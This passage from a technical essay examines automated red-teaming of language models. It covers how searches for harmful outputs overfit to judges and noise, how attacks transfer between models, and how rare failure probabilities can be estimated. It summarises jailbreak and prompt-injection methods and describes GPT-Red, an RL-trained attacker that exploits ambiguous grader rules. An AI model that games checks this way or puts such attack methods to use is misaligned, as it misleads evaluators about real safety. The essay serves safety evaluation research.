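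Smith, Barr and colleagues measured how often this happens in their 2015 paper, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs, all written by students in a programming course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and an automatic tool generated most of the other to cover every branch of a reference solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, searched for patches that passed the instructor's tests. The researchers then ran the patched programs on the other set, which the search had not used.

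Every patch necessarily passed all the tests that guided its creation, but the median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. The held-out sets had six to ten tests each, so a typical patch failed about two of them. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the patch was at least as likely to break working behaviour as to fix faulty behaviour.

Patches overfitted less when the tests guiding them were more thorough. Patches guided by the instructor's tests did much better on the automatic tests than patches guided by the automatic tests did on the instructor's. Combining several patches for the same fault helped only slightly. The students also overfitted when they corrected their own programs, and neither tool did significantly better. Incomplete tests therefore seem to cause the overfitting in both the students' and the tools' patches.

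A search for harmful outputs has the same structure, with a prompt in place of the patch and a judge in place of the tests. A high score from the judge that guided the search is like a patch passing the tests used to find it. Finding out how much of the apparent harm is real requires a second measure that the search did not use.

### How selection collects a judge's mistakes

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a search's first prompts draws a harmful answer, and another 10 in 1,000 draw harmless answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful, perhaps because of a menacing tone. Both kinds of prompt get high scores, so suppose also that each leaves twice as many descendants per round as the other prompts do, and that the descendants behave like their parents. After ten rounds, both groups have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, relative to the rest. About 8% of the prompts then draw harmful answers,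 84% draw harmless answers that the judge scores as harmful, and 8% do neither.

The share of prompts that the judge flags has risen from about 1% to 92%, but only one flagged prompt in eleven is a real failure, the same as at the start. Selection by the judge's score multiplies real failures and false positives equally, so it can't separate them. The ratio could even get worse if the property that causes false positives survives rewording more easily than the property that causes harm.

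In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) measured how many apparently successful attacks were confirmed on re-examination. The study ran automated attacks on three of Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests. One model scored the answers during the attack. Five judge models from different companies then re-examined every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four judges called the answer harmful. The table shows the share of apparent successes that were confirmed.

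| Attack method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback (PAP) | 55.2% | 54.1% | 71.8% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals (PAIR) | 15.5% | 29.6% | – |
| Branching search over rewrites (TAP) | 54.4% | 59.9% | 93.8% |

Repeated rewriting did worst. It ran up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams and stopped as soon as the scorer reported a success, so each request allowed up to 96 chances for a scoring error. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 96 answers is 1 − 0.98⁹⁶, or 86%. The number of chances can't be the full explanation, because the branching search also examined several answers per request and its successes survived about as often as those of the single rewrite. The high figure for Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret because a different model did the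 scoring in that round.

The result of a second check depends on the judge. Of the 6,840 apparent successes, the strictest of the five judges called 20% harmful and the most lenient called 66.5% harmful.

A score can also mislead because of how its designer defined success. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) ran MAP-Elites on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The fitness function gave 0 for a refusal, 0.3 for a relevant but harmless answer and 1 for a relevant harmful answer. The first version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack and reported success rates of 34% to 69%. The second version also required the answer to be harmful, which eliminated between half and two-thirds of the original successes and lowered the rates to between 12% and 34%.

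A search that is itself a trained model can learn to exploit such gaps. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-Red, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack other models. Most of its training concerned prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page, email or file makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. It also learned to seek harmful answers, with a rubric that measured how close an answer came to the worst possible one.

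The researchers blocked several ways of earning this reward without exposing a material failure. Automatic checks gave no reward for attacks that broke the rules of the exercise, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not control. For harmful answers, they added two more filters. One rejected prompts that already contained the forbidden content and only asked the model to transform it, such as by translating it, since the answer would tell the user nothing materially new. The other rejected prompts that didn't resemble a plausible conversation.

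In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a model was told never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its output for them. The attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program applied the rule literally and counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases.

These errors matter more as real failures become rarer. When the researchers ran a set of human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a person checked it and found that the attack had failed.

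### The best of a thousand lucky answers

Even a perfect judge can't prevent overfitting to noise. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts that are all equally good. Each has a true mean score of 0.2, and single answers vary around that mean in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

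0.2 + 3.24 × 0.1 ≈ 0.52

The search reports a prompt that scores 0.52, but the same prompt scores 0.2 on average when a tester sends it again. Searching 10,000 prompts widens this gap by raising the best observed score to about 0.59, although no prompt is any better than before. Averaging several answers per prompt narrows the gap. With 1,000 prompts, the best average is about 0.30 with ten answers per prompt and 0.23 with a hundred.

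In practice, some prompts are better than others, so a high score is partly luck and partly merit. If the true means have variance V and the noise has variance σ², and both are normal, then

expected true score = μ + V / (V + σ²) × (observed score − μ)

where μ is the average over all prompts. Suppose the true means have a standard deviation of 0.05, half that of the noise. Then V / (V + σ²) is 0.2, and the best of 1,000 observed scores is about 0.56. The expected true score of that prompt is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.36, or about 0.27. The search has found a prompt that is better than average, but four-fifths of its apparent advantage is luck.

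Noise can also misdirect the search. EvoTox keeps a parent prompt until a new prompt scores at least as high. If a prompt with a true mean of 0.2 once scores 0.52, a better prompt with a true mean of 0.3 has only a 1.4% chance of replacing it when scored on a single answer.

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) uses an evolutionary search of this kind. It evolves prompts against Llama 3.1 8B and scores each prompt once, using Perspective to rate the answer's toxicity. After ten runs, Shelar and Desell collected the 437 best distinct prompts. If a prompt had occurred more than once, they kept its highest score, which further favours answers that scored high by chance.

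They then sent each prompt once to six other models. The mean toxicity score was 0.342 on the original model and between 0.158 and 0.240 on the others, a drop of 30% to 54%. They interpret this as weaker but meaningful transfer. However, the 0.342 is the mean of the scores used to select the prompts, while the other means come from new answers, so some drop would be likely even if the other models were identical to the original.

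The spread of the scores also suggests an effect of selection. On the original model, no selected prompt scored below 0.279, and the standard deviation was 0.050, compared with 0.089 to 0.121 on the other models. Selecting prompts by a threshold produces a narrow distribution with a sharp lower limit, and the scores of fresh answers from the original model might well have been more spread out.

To find out, a tester would send the 437 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B again, several times each, and use the new averages as the baseline. If the mean stayed near 0.34, the losses on other models would be real. If it fell to 0.25, the prompts would look weaker than before, but they would have transferred almost without loss to Qwen 2.5 7B, where they averaged 0.240.

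### Other models and later versions

Several papers report that attacks transfer well between models. Prompts that *VERA* (2025) generated against GPT-3.5 succeeded 78.9% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 60.9% on Baichuan2 7B. *AutoRed* (2025) found that prompts developed on small open models also worked on much larger ones and on commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. All of these models are now outdated.

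A high transfer rate is also ambiguous unless it is compared with the success rate of requests that no search has altered. If a model gives a harmful answer to half of all harmful requests, prompts optimised for another model will probably succeed about half the time, even if the optimisation contributed nothing.

Mitra's study allows this comparison. Mitra evolved a set of attacks on each of four Gemma generations, then replayed each set on the other three. The table gives the share of harmful answers for the three generations that have detailed replay figures.

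| Model attacked | Attacks evolved on it | Attacks evolved on other generations | Original requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 4.6% |

The replayed attacks did worse than the original requests on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and about equally well on Gemma 1. The search's gains were almost entirely specific to the model it had run on. Of the attacks evolved on Gemma 3, 33.7% succeeded there and 2.4% succeeded on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of those that succeeded on Gemma 3 also succeeded on Gemma 4.

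Random variation in the answers can't explain this, because Mitra set the models to choose their most probable output each time. The judge's errors explain some of it. A larger model confirmed only 34 of 46 harmful verdicts in a sample of high-scoring answers, and errors that depend on one model's phrasing won't recur with another model. But removing a quarter of the successes on Gemma 3 would still leave about 25%. The comparison with the original requests is less certain, because the replayed sets included attacks that had failed on their original model, and many attacks disguised the request in an encoding, such as Base64, that another model generation may handle differently.

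Gemma 3 answered 44% to 46% of the replayed attacks without refusing, but most of those answers were harmless. The looser definition of success, which counts any answer that isn't a refusal, would therefore have overstated how many attacks transferred.

In an early experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against nine models and tried the attacks found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. When they trained it against a single model instead, it often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Attacks from its main training run succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

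The general idea behind an attack may still work on other models when its exact wording does not. One style of attack that GPT-Red discovered worked, in many variations, on a wide range of models. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 after minimal adaptation, although it did not measure how often. Allowing adaptation is a looser standard than replaying the same text, so an attack that needs rewriting for each version will look overfitted in Mitra's test but not in *REPRO*'s.

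Evidence is mixed on whether readable prompts transfer better between models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that PAIR's readable prompts transferred better than GCG's strings of odd characters on most of the older models it tested. But in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), which measured transfer between large and small models, GCG's prompts transferred more reliably than AutoDAN's readable ones. Transfer stayed high throughout GCG's search. With AutoDAN it fluctuated, and for some models it improved as the search went on, so a longer search doesn't always produce more specialised prompts.

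A newer version can also have weaknesses that the old one lacked. On the two attack methods that Franco ran against all three models, the confirmed success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The attacks on Fable 5.1 came from a newer attacking model, which may account for part of its higher rate. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical requests, Fable 5 on misinformation, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, so a tester who only replayed an old version's failures would be testing the wrong areas.

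### Repairing the fault or the examples

Correcting the courier's condition fixes the error for every 20 kg parcel. Training a language model on failing prompts, however, changes millions of parameters slightly, and the model may learn to resist those prompts without losing the underlying weakness. Similarly, a patch can pass the tests that guided it without fixing the fault. Retraining on failures reduced the number of new failures in Shihab and Afrin's small experiment on reward models, but GPT-Red provides evidence on a much larger scale.

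OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test for overfitting, Wallace and colleagues measured each attack's success over several trials, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out some entire datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group, and 89% in the best one. On one especially difficult class of attack, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

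The model evidently learned more than the training examples, since it had never seen the held-out attacks. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate how much of the gain came from GPT-Red. A smaller, less confounded experiment trained defenders against different kinds of attacker. The defenders whose attacker learned alongside them improved fastest and ended up most robust on held-out tests.

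The repair was partial, as a substantial share of attacks in some held-out groups still succeeded. Many of the tests also used GPT-Red's own attacks, so a model could do well by learning to resist that particular attacker. The human-written attacks are a useful check, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, but people had written them for earlier models and had not adapted them to GPT-5.6. The evidence also mostly concerns prompt injection, and the researchers say GPT-Red has had less training on harmful answers.

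Repairs can work across one category of harm but do little for another. The success rate of Mitra's attacks fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4 for cybercrime, but only from 80% to 53% for misinformation. The cause is unknown because Mitra had no access to Google's training methods, and the misinformation figure is very uncertain because it comes from three runs per model.

### What a single verified failure is worth

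A tester may reply that a test doesn't need to generalize to be useful. A single verified harmful answer disproves the claim that the model never gives such answers. If a chatbot reveals a customer's address, the company has a problem whether or not the same prompt works on next year's model. Similarly, security engineers don't dismiss a working exploit because it affects only one version of a program.

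This holds even for failures that a search found partly by luck. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time. A fresh sample will usually be harmless, but an attacker who sends the prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. One published prompt can also reach thousands of users, so a failure that depends on exact wording can still do widespread harm.

The reply does not help with overfitting to the score, because a harmless answer that the judge wrongly scored as harmful isn't a failure. The reply also covers only some uses of the result. One verified failure is enough to justify a correction or a warning, but it doesn't show that a model is weak on a whole topic, that one model is safer than another, or that training on the failure will prevent similar ones. Those conclusions require Premise 4 to hold in full.

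### Checking what a search has found

Four checks, made after the search has ended, separate real and general failures from overfitted ones.

1. Use a held-out judge. A judge that took no part in the search, preferably from another developer, rates each reported answer against a written policy and not against the model's earlier answers. People then read a random sample of what it accepts and what it rejects. If the tester feeds these verdicts back into the search, the judge is no longer held out.

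2. Draw fresh samples. The tester discards the answer that led the search to keep the prompt and collects, say, 20 new ones. If the true failure rate is 20%, at least one of them will be harmful with a probability of 99%. If all 20 are harmless, the rate is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence. The new average replaces the old score in every later comparison.

3. Try paraphrases. The tester has a different model from the one used in the search write about ten paraphrases of each prompt, and fixes the list before seeing any answers. Ordinary requests on the same topic serve as the baseline. If the paraphrases fail no more often than the baseline, the failure depends on the wording. If they fail nearly as often as the original, it probably reflects a broader weakness.

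4. Test a second model version. The tester runs the prompts, the paraphrases and the baseline requests on an earlier or later version, again with several answers each. If the developer has trained the later version on the original prompts, their success or failure says little about the repair. The tester then needs the paraphrases and a new search against the repaired model, with the same budget as the first.

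## From failures found to failure probabilities

A tester who has checked a prompt in these ways knows that it fails and roughly how often. Under Premise 5, such failures are also evidence about failures too rare to find by chance. Whether they are depends on what the tester knows about how the search chose its inputs.

### Two kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because an input causes it in few of its answers. Let q(x) be the chance that prompt x yields a failure when the model answers it once, and let D(x) be the chance that a user sends x. The failure probability over all uses is then

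p = Σ D(x) · q(x)

Suppose one version of the railway chatbot always gives a harmful answer to one message in 10,000 and never to any other, so q(x) is 1 for those messages and 0 for the rest. In a second version, every message has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer. Both versions have p = 1/10,000, so users see harmful answers equally often.

However, a tester who sends 100 random messages 100 times each has a 63% chance of seeing a failure in the second version but only a 1% chance in the first. Sending 10,000 random messages once each gives a 63% chance in both.

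Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often the second kind of rarity occurs. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. They first had each model answer using its most probable next token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

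| Model | Most probable answer | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these requests may be counted only because the judge, StrongREJECT, flagged harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that people rejected most of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts on attack outputs. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that never draw a harmful answer would still appear in the last column. But if it errs about equally often on every model, false alarms can account for no more than about 17.9% of requests, the figure for Olmo. Most of the requests counted for the two Llama models would then be real cases of rare harmful answers.

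### What passing tests can establish

Random tests can put an upper limit on the failure probability even if none of them fails. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. For 3,000 tests, this chance is 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.001. A tester who sees no failure in 3,000 tests can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about 0.1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/n.

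For a popular service, 0.1% is not very reassuring. If one answer in a million is harmful, 100,000 tests have only a 9.5% chance of including a failure, while 100 million uses will produce about 100 harmful answers.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent draws from D. Three thousand answers to 100 prompts, 30 for each, are not independent. If the failures come from a few prompts that always fail, the tester has effectively run 100 tests, and the limit is about 3% instead of 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only three-quarters of them, the limit for 3,000 independent tests rises to 0.13%.

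### Why a search's failures can't simply be counted

If 300 of a search's 1,000 tests fail, 30% is the failure rate only for the inputs the search chose. A better search would raise that rate without any change to the system. The tests also aren't independent, since many of the 300 failing prompts may descend from the same parent prompt.

The number of failures found can even rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose each system can receive a million different messages, all equally likely. System A fails on ten messages, which lie close together where the search's score rises smoothly toward them. System B fails on 1,000 messages, but they are scattered across a region where the score is flat. A search may find all ten failures in A and none in B, although B fails 100 times as often.

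Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimisation can find behaviours too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck.

A verified failure sets a lower limit on p, because p must be at least D(x) · q(x). But people seldom send exactly the same long message. If the probability of a particular 20-word message is 10^−30, the limit is only 10^−30 even if that message always fails, which is practically useless to the tester. A useful limit requires the total probability of all the messages that share the weakness, and an ordinary search doesn't measure that.

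### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester favour inputs that are likely to fail and then correct for having done so. The tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution G instead of D. Since

Σ D(x) · q(x) = Σ G(x) · [D(x) / G(x)] · q(x)

the tester can estimate p from n draws as

p̂ = (1/n) Σ [D(xᵢ) / G(xᵢ)] · hᵢ

where hᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 otherwise. The ratio D(xᵢ)/G(xᵢ) is the weight of the test. An input that is 500 times as common in the tests as in real use counts for 1/500 of a failure.

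Suppose that 0.1% of messages to the railway chatbot concern expired tickets, that 1% of these get a harmful answer, and that no other messages do. The failure probability is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, so 1,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of including a failure. If the tester instead uses half of the 1,000 tests on expired tickets, each of those 500 tests has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About five of them will fail, which gives an estimate of 5 × 0.002/1,000, equal to the true probability of one in 100,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

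The method underestimates the failure probability if the proposal misses a region of failures. Suppose that messages about lost luggage also make up 0.1% of the total and that 10% of them get a harmful answer. The true failure probability is then 11 in 100,000, but if the proposal never draws a message about luggage, the estimate stays at about one in 100,000. Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the error, because every run gives a similar figure and the estimate looks precise.

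The estimate is correct on average as long as G gives some chance to every input that can fail, but if that chance is tiny, hardly any single run will give the right answer. Suppose G draws a luggage message once in 100,000 tests, so that each such message has a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100. Out of 1,000 runs of 1,000 tests, about 999 will include no luggage failure, and their estimates will be far too low. The remaining run will include one, which adds 100/1,000 to its estimate and makes it far too high, at over 10%.

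A common safeguard is to draw some of the tests from D. If half come from D, no weight can exceed 2, so a single failure can't dominate the estimate. The sample may still miss regions that are rare in D.

Importance sampling also requires the weights, which most searches for harmful outputs don't provide. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that any method of finding failures can be used for importance sampling, provided that the tester can compute these weights. For a prompt that EvoTox has rewritten ten times, nobody can calculate G(x), because it is the total probability of all the sequences of rewrites and selections that could have led to that prompt.

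Searches over features come closer. Suppose a tester draws a vector v of topic, style and language, and a language model then turns it into a sentence. If R(x | v) is the chance that the model writes sentence x for that vector, the weight of the pair is

D(v) · R(x | v) / [G(v) · R(x | v)] = D(v) / G(v)

The writing model's probabilities cancel, so the tester only needs to know how common each vector is in use and in the tests. An evolving population has no fixed G(v), but a tester could use the results of a search such as STELLAR's to choose one and then draw fresh vectors from it. The estimate would apply to the sentences that the writing model produces, and to real users only to the extent that they phrase such requests similarly.

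### Splitting: a search that keeps track of probability

Multilevel splitting is closer still to evolutionary search. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let s(x) be a score that reaches τ when the system fails, and let L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ be thresholds on the way there. As Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, set out,

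P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

A tester can estimate each factor in turn:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and score them.
2. Set the threshold so that the best 100 reach it, and record the factor 100/1,000.
3. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Change each copy several times at random, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold.
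5. Return to step 2, and stop when the threshold reaches τ.

If the method takes six rounds and keeps a tenth of the inputs in each, the estimate is (1/10)^6, or one in a million. This uses 6,000 inputs plus the changes in step 4, instead of several million random tests.

Steps 2 to 4 are selection and mutation, but with one additional rule. The changes must keep the inputs in the same proportions as they occur in D above the threshold. The usual way to ensure this is to accept a change from x to x′ with probability

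min(1, D(x′) · K(x | x′) / [D(x) · K(x′ | x)])

where K(x′ | x) is the chance that the change operator turns x into x′. An ordinary evolutionary search accepts any variant that scores well, including messages that almost nobody would send. Multiplying its survival rates therefore doesn't give the failure probability.

Splitting relies on Premises 1 and 2 as much as any guided search does. If all refusals get the same score, no threshold can separate those closer to failure from the rest. If some failures are surrounded by low-scoring inputs, the search discards those inputs early and the estimate comes out too low, as it does when a proposal misses a region.

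### Rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton made the first systematic test of such methods on language models. The test covered only the first kind of rarity, because the models always output the most probable token. They used three tiny transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random Python tokens or Spanish words. A model "failed" when it predicted a particular token next. They ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, too few to produce most of the tokens by chance.

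Two of the methods used importance sampling and chose inputs with the help of the model's gradients. Two others, called activation extrapolation, estimated the probability without searching for failing inputs. The better of these recorded the model's internal activations on random inputs, split each into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of the artificial activations that would produce the token.

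Importance sampling did best, followed by this recombination method, but Wu and Hilton give an example in which importance sampling would fail. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produced a given output, but it would be easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random. A tester may therefore be able to estimate the probability of a failure that no search can find.

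Parulekar and Liu returned to the same models and data with a version of multilevel splitting. Its score is the margin by which the model rates the target token above every other token. This resembles a branch distance and rises well before the target token becomes the most likely one. Because text is hard to change in small steps, the method varies the activations instead. It draws them from a statistical model fitted to real activations, so its estimates depend on the quality of that fit, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. There may also be no text that would produce the activations the method finds.

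They also showed that the best method depends on how the tester scores errors. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate p̂ is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

If p is one in a million, the loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned when it found no failing input. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before computing the loss. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has the true probabilities in practice, and they propose a loss that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

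When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. The heavier penalty makes sense for someone deciding whether to release a model, but a method can score well under it just by overestimating.

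### Rare answers to a single prompt

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the second kind of rarity. They kept the prompt fixed and sampled answers from an unsafe version of the model, which they made by shifting the model's internal activations. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

An unsafe version that differs too much from the original gives many harmful answers that the original would almost never produce, so the estimate depends on a few large weights. The researchers reduced this problem by blending the two models' probabilities for each token and by switching back to the original model partway through an answer. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

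With 500 to 1,000 samples, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. It could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including any failures.

The comparison can't confirm the method's much smaller estimates, some of which are below one in a million. Ten thousand ordinary samples will almost certainly contain no failure that rare, and the researchers left out requests for which the ordinary estimate was zero. Both the estimate and the check could also miss harmful answers that the unsafe version hardly ever gives.

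The researchers then had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. The paraphrases often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. An accurate estimate of q(x) for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to p, which averages over everything users might send.

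### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a sample

Jones and colleagues start from a random sample of prompts and estimate q(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for each one. An ordinary test gives the same result for 1,000 prompts that the model refuses, but the elicitation probabilities of those prompts may range from one in a billion to one in a hundred. How quickly prompts become rarer as the probability rises suggests how high the probabilities would go in a larger sample.

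The forecast uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one prompt in n has a higher elicitation probability. The researchers assume that, for large n, −log Q(n) is a power law in n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose one in 100 prompts in a sample of 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it is multiplied by two-thirds. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for one prompt in 10,000, and once more gives 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst prompt in the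 sample. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest values.

They tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 requests for each. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them. In most tests, a "failure" meant producing one specified sentence, because its probability can be calculated without sampling. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

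The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the values instead of using just the highest, underestimated it in 72%.

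In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers per request and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − q(x₁)) × (1 − q(x₂)) × … × (1 − q(xₙ))

The chance of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. These forecasts, when made from 1,000 requests, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

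The method predicts rare failures from the near misses in a random sample, which must come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Prompts optimised by a guided search would invalidate its forecasts, because the search selects them for high elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour, and their largest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude.

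Angell and colleagues used their own estimates of q(x) for a similar purpose. They successfully predicted, from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, how likely the rest were to include a prompt above a given level of risk. This was an easy test because the 25 paraphrases of each request were divided at random, so the "unseen" prompts would mostly have been new wordings of requests already represented in the 30%.

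### Discovery probability and adaptive bias

Software testers face the same problem when a fuzzer runs for weeks without finding a bug. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a solution from ecology. A biologist who has caught 1,000 insects can estimate the chance that the next one belongs to a new species. In testing, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is some feature of the run, such as the path the input takes through the program.

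The Good–Turing estimate of this discovery probability is

Û = f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. To see why, set aside one test at random. The chance that its species appears in none of the other tests is exactly f₁/n. If no test has failed, every possible failure belongs to a species not yet seen, so the discovery probability is also an upper limit on the failure probability. Böhme's framework assumes that the same input always gives the same result, but a tester can treat random choices as part of the input. For a language model, one input would be a prompt together with the random numbers used to sample its answer.

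Suppose a tester sends 10,000 random messages to the railway chatbot, sorts the answers into kinds and finds 20 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next answer will be of a new kind is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. If none of the answers was harmful, this is a looser limit on harm than the 0.03% that follows from 3/n. The estimate is more useful for judging whether further testing is likely to reveal anything new. It also depends on how finely the tester sorts the answers, since with only three kinds it would soon fall to zero.

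One test can also belong to several species, as when a single run covers many parts of a program. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that f₁/n can then exceed 1. In their example, a first run that covers 23 parts gives an estimate of 23. They instead count the tests that contain at least one species seen only once. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to about a fifth.

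These estimates assume that the chance of finding each species stays roughly the same throughout testing, which isn't true of guided search. A guided fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and varies them further, so it becomes more likely to find species near those inputs. This is called adaptive bias. In one of Böhme's examples, a forecast from the first ten minutes of fuzzing put coverage at 71.7% after 15 minutes, but actual coverage reached 83.3%.

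Böhme expected the bias to fade as a campaign went on and found the estimates reasonably accurate in a first study. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

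Corrections for this bias remain rough. Lee and Böhme used the same eight programs to test three estimators intended for guided fuzzing. One underestimated the discovery probability by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. The other two overestimated it by average factors of about 70 and 33. An evolutionary search on prompts has the same bias, since it also varies prompts that have worked before. A long stretch without new failures may only mean that the search hasn't yet found the prompt that leads to the next group of them.

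### Existence, frequency and worst case

Which method a tester needs depends on the question.

| Question | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system fail in this way? | Guided search, followed by independent checks | Finding nothing doesn't rule out failures |
| How often does it fail in use? | Random tests, or importance sampling and splitting for rarer failures | The tester must know the distribution of use, and the rarer failures also require computable probabilities |
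| How often does this prompt fail? | Repeated sampling, or importance sampling over answers | The result may not hold for a paraphrase |
| How risky is the worst of the next n prompts? | Extreme-value forecast from a random sample | The prompts in use must resemble the sample |
| How bad is the worst possible prompt? | Guided search, for a lower limit only | An upper limit needs a guarantee about untested prompts |

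Premise 5 fails for the searches that testers usually run on language models, because these searches don't record how likely users are to send each input. It can hold for importance sampling and splitting, which do record this, but researchers have mostly tested those methods on tiny models or fixed prompts.
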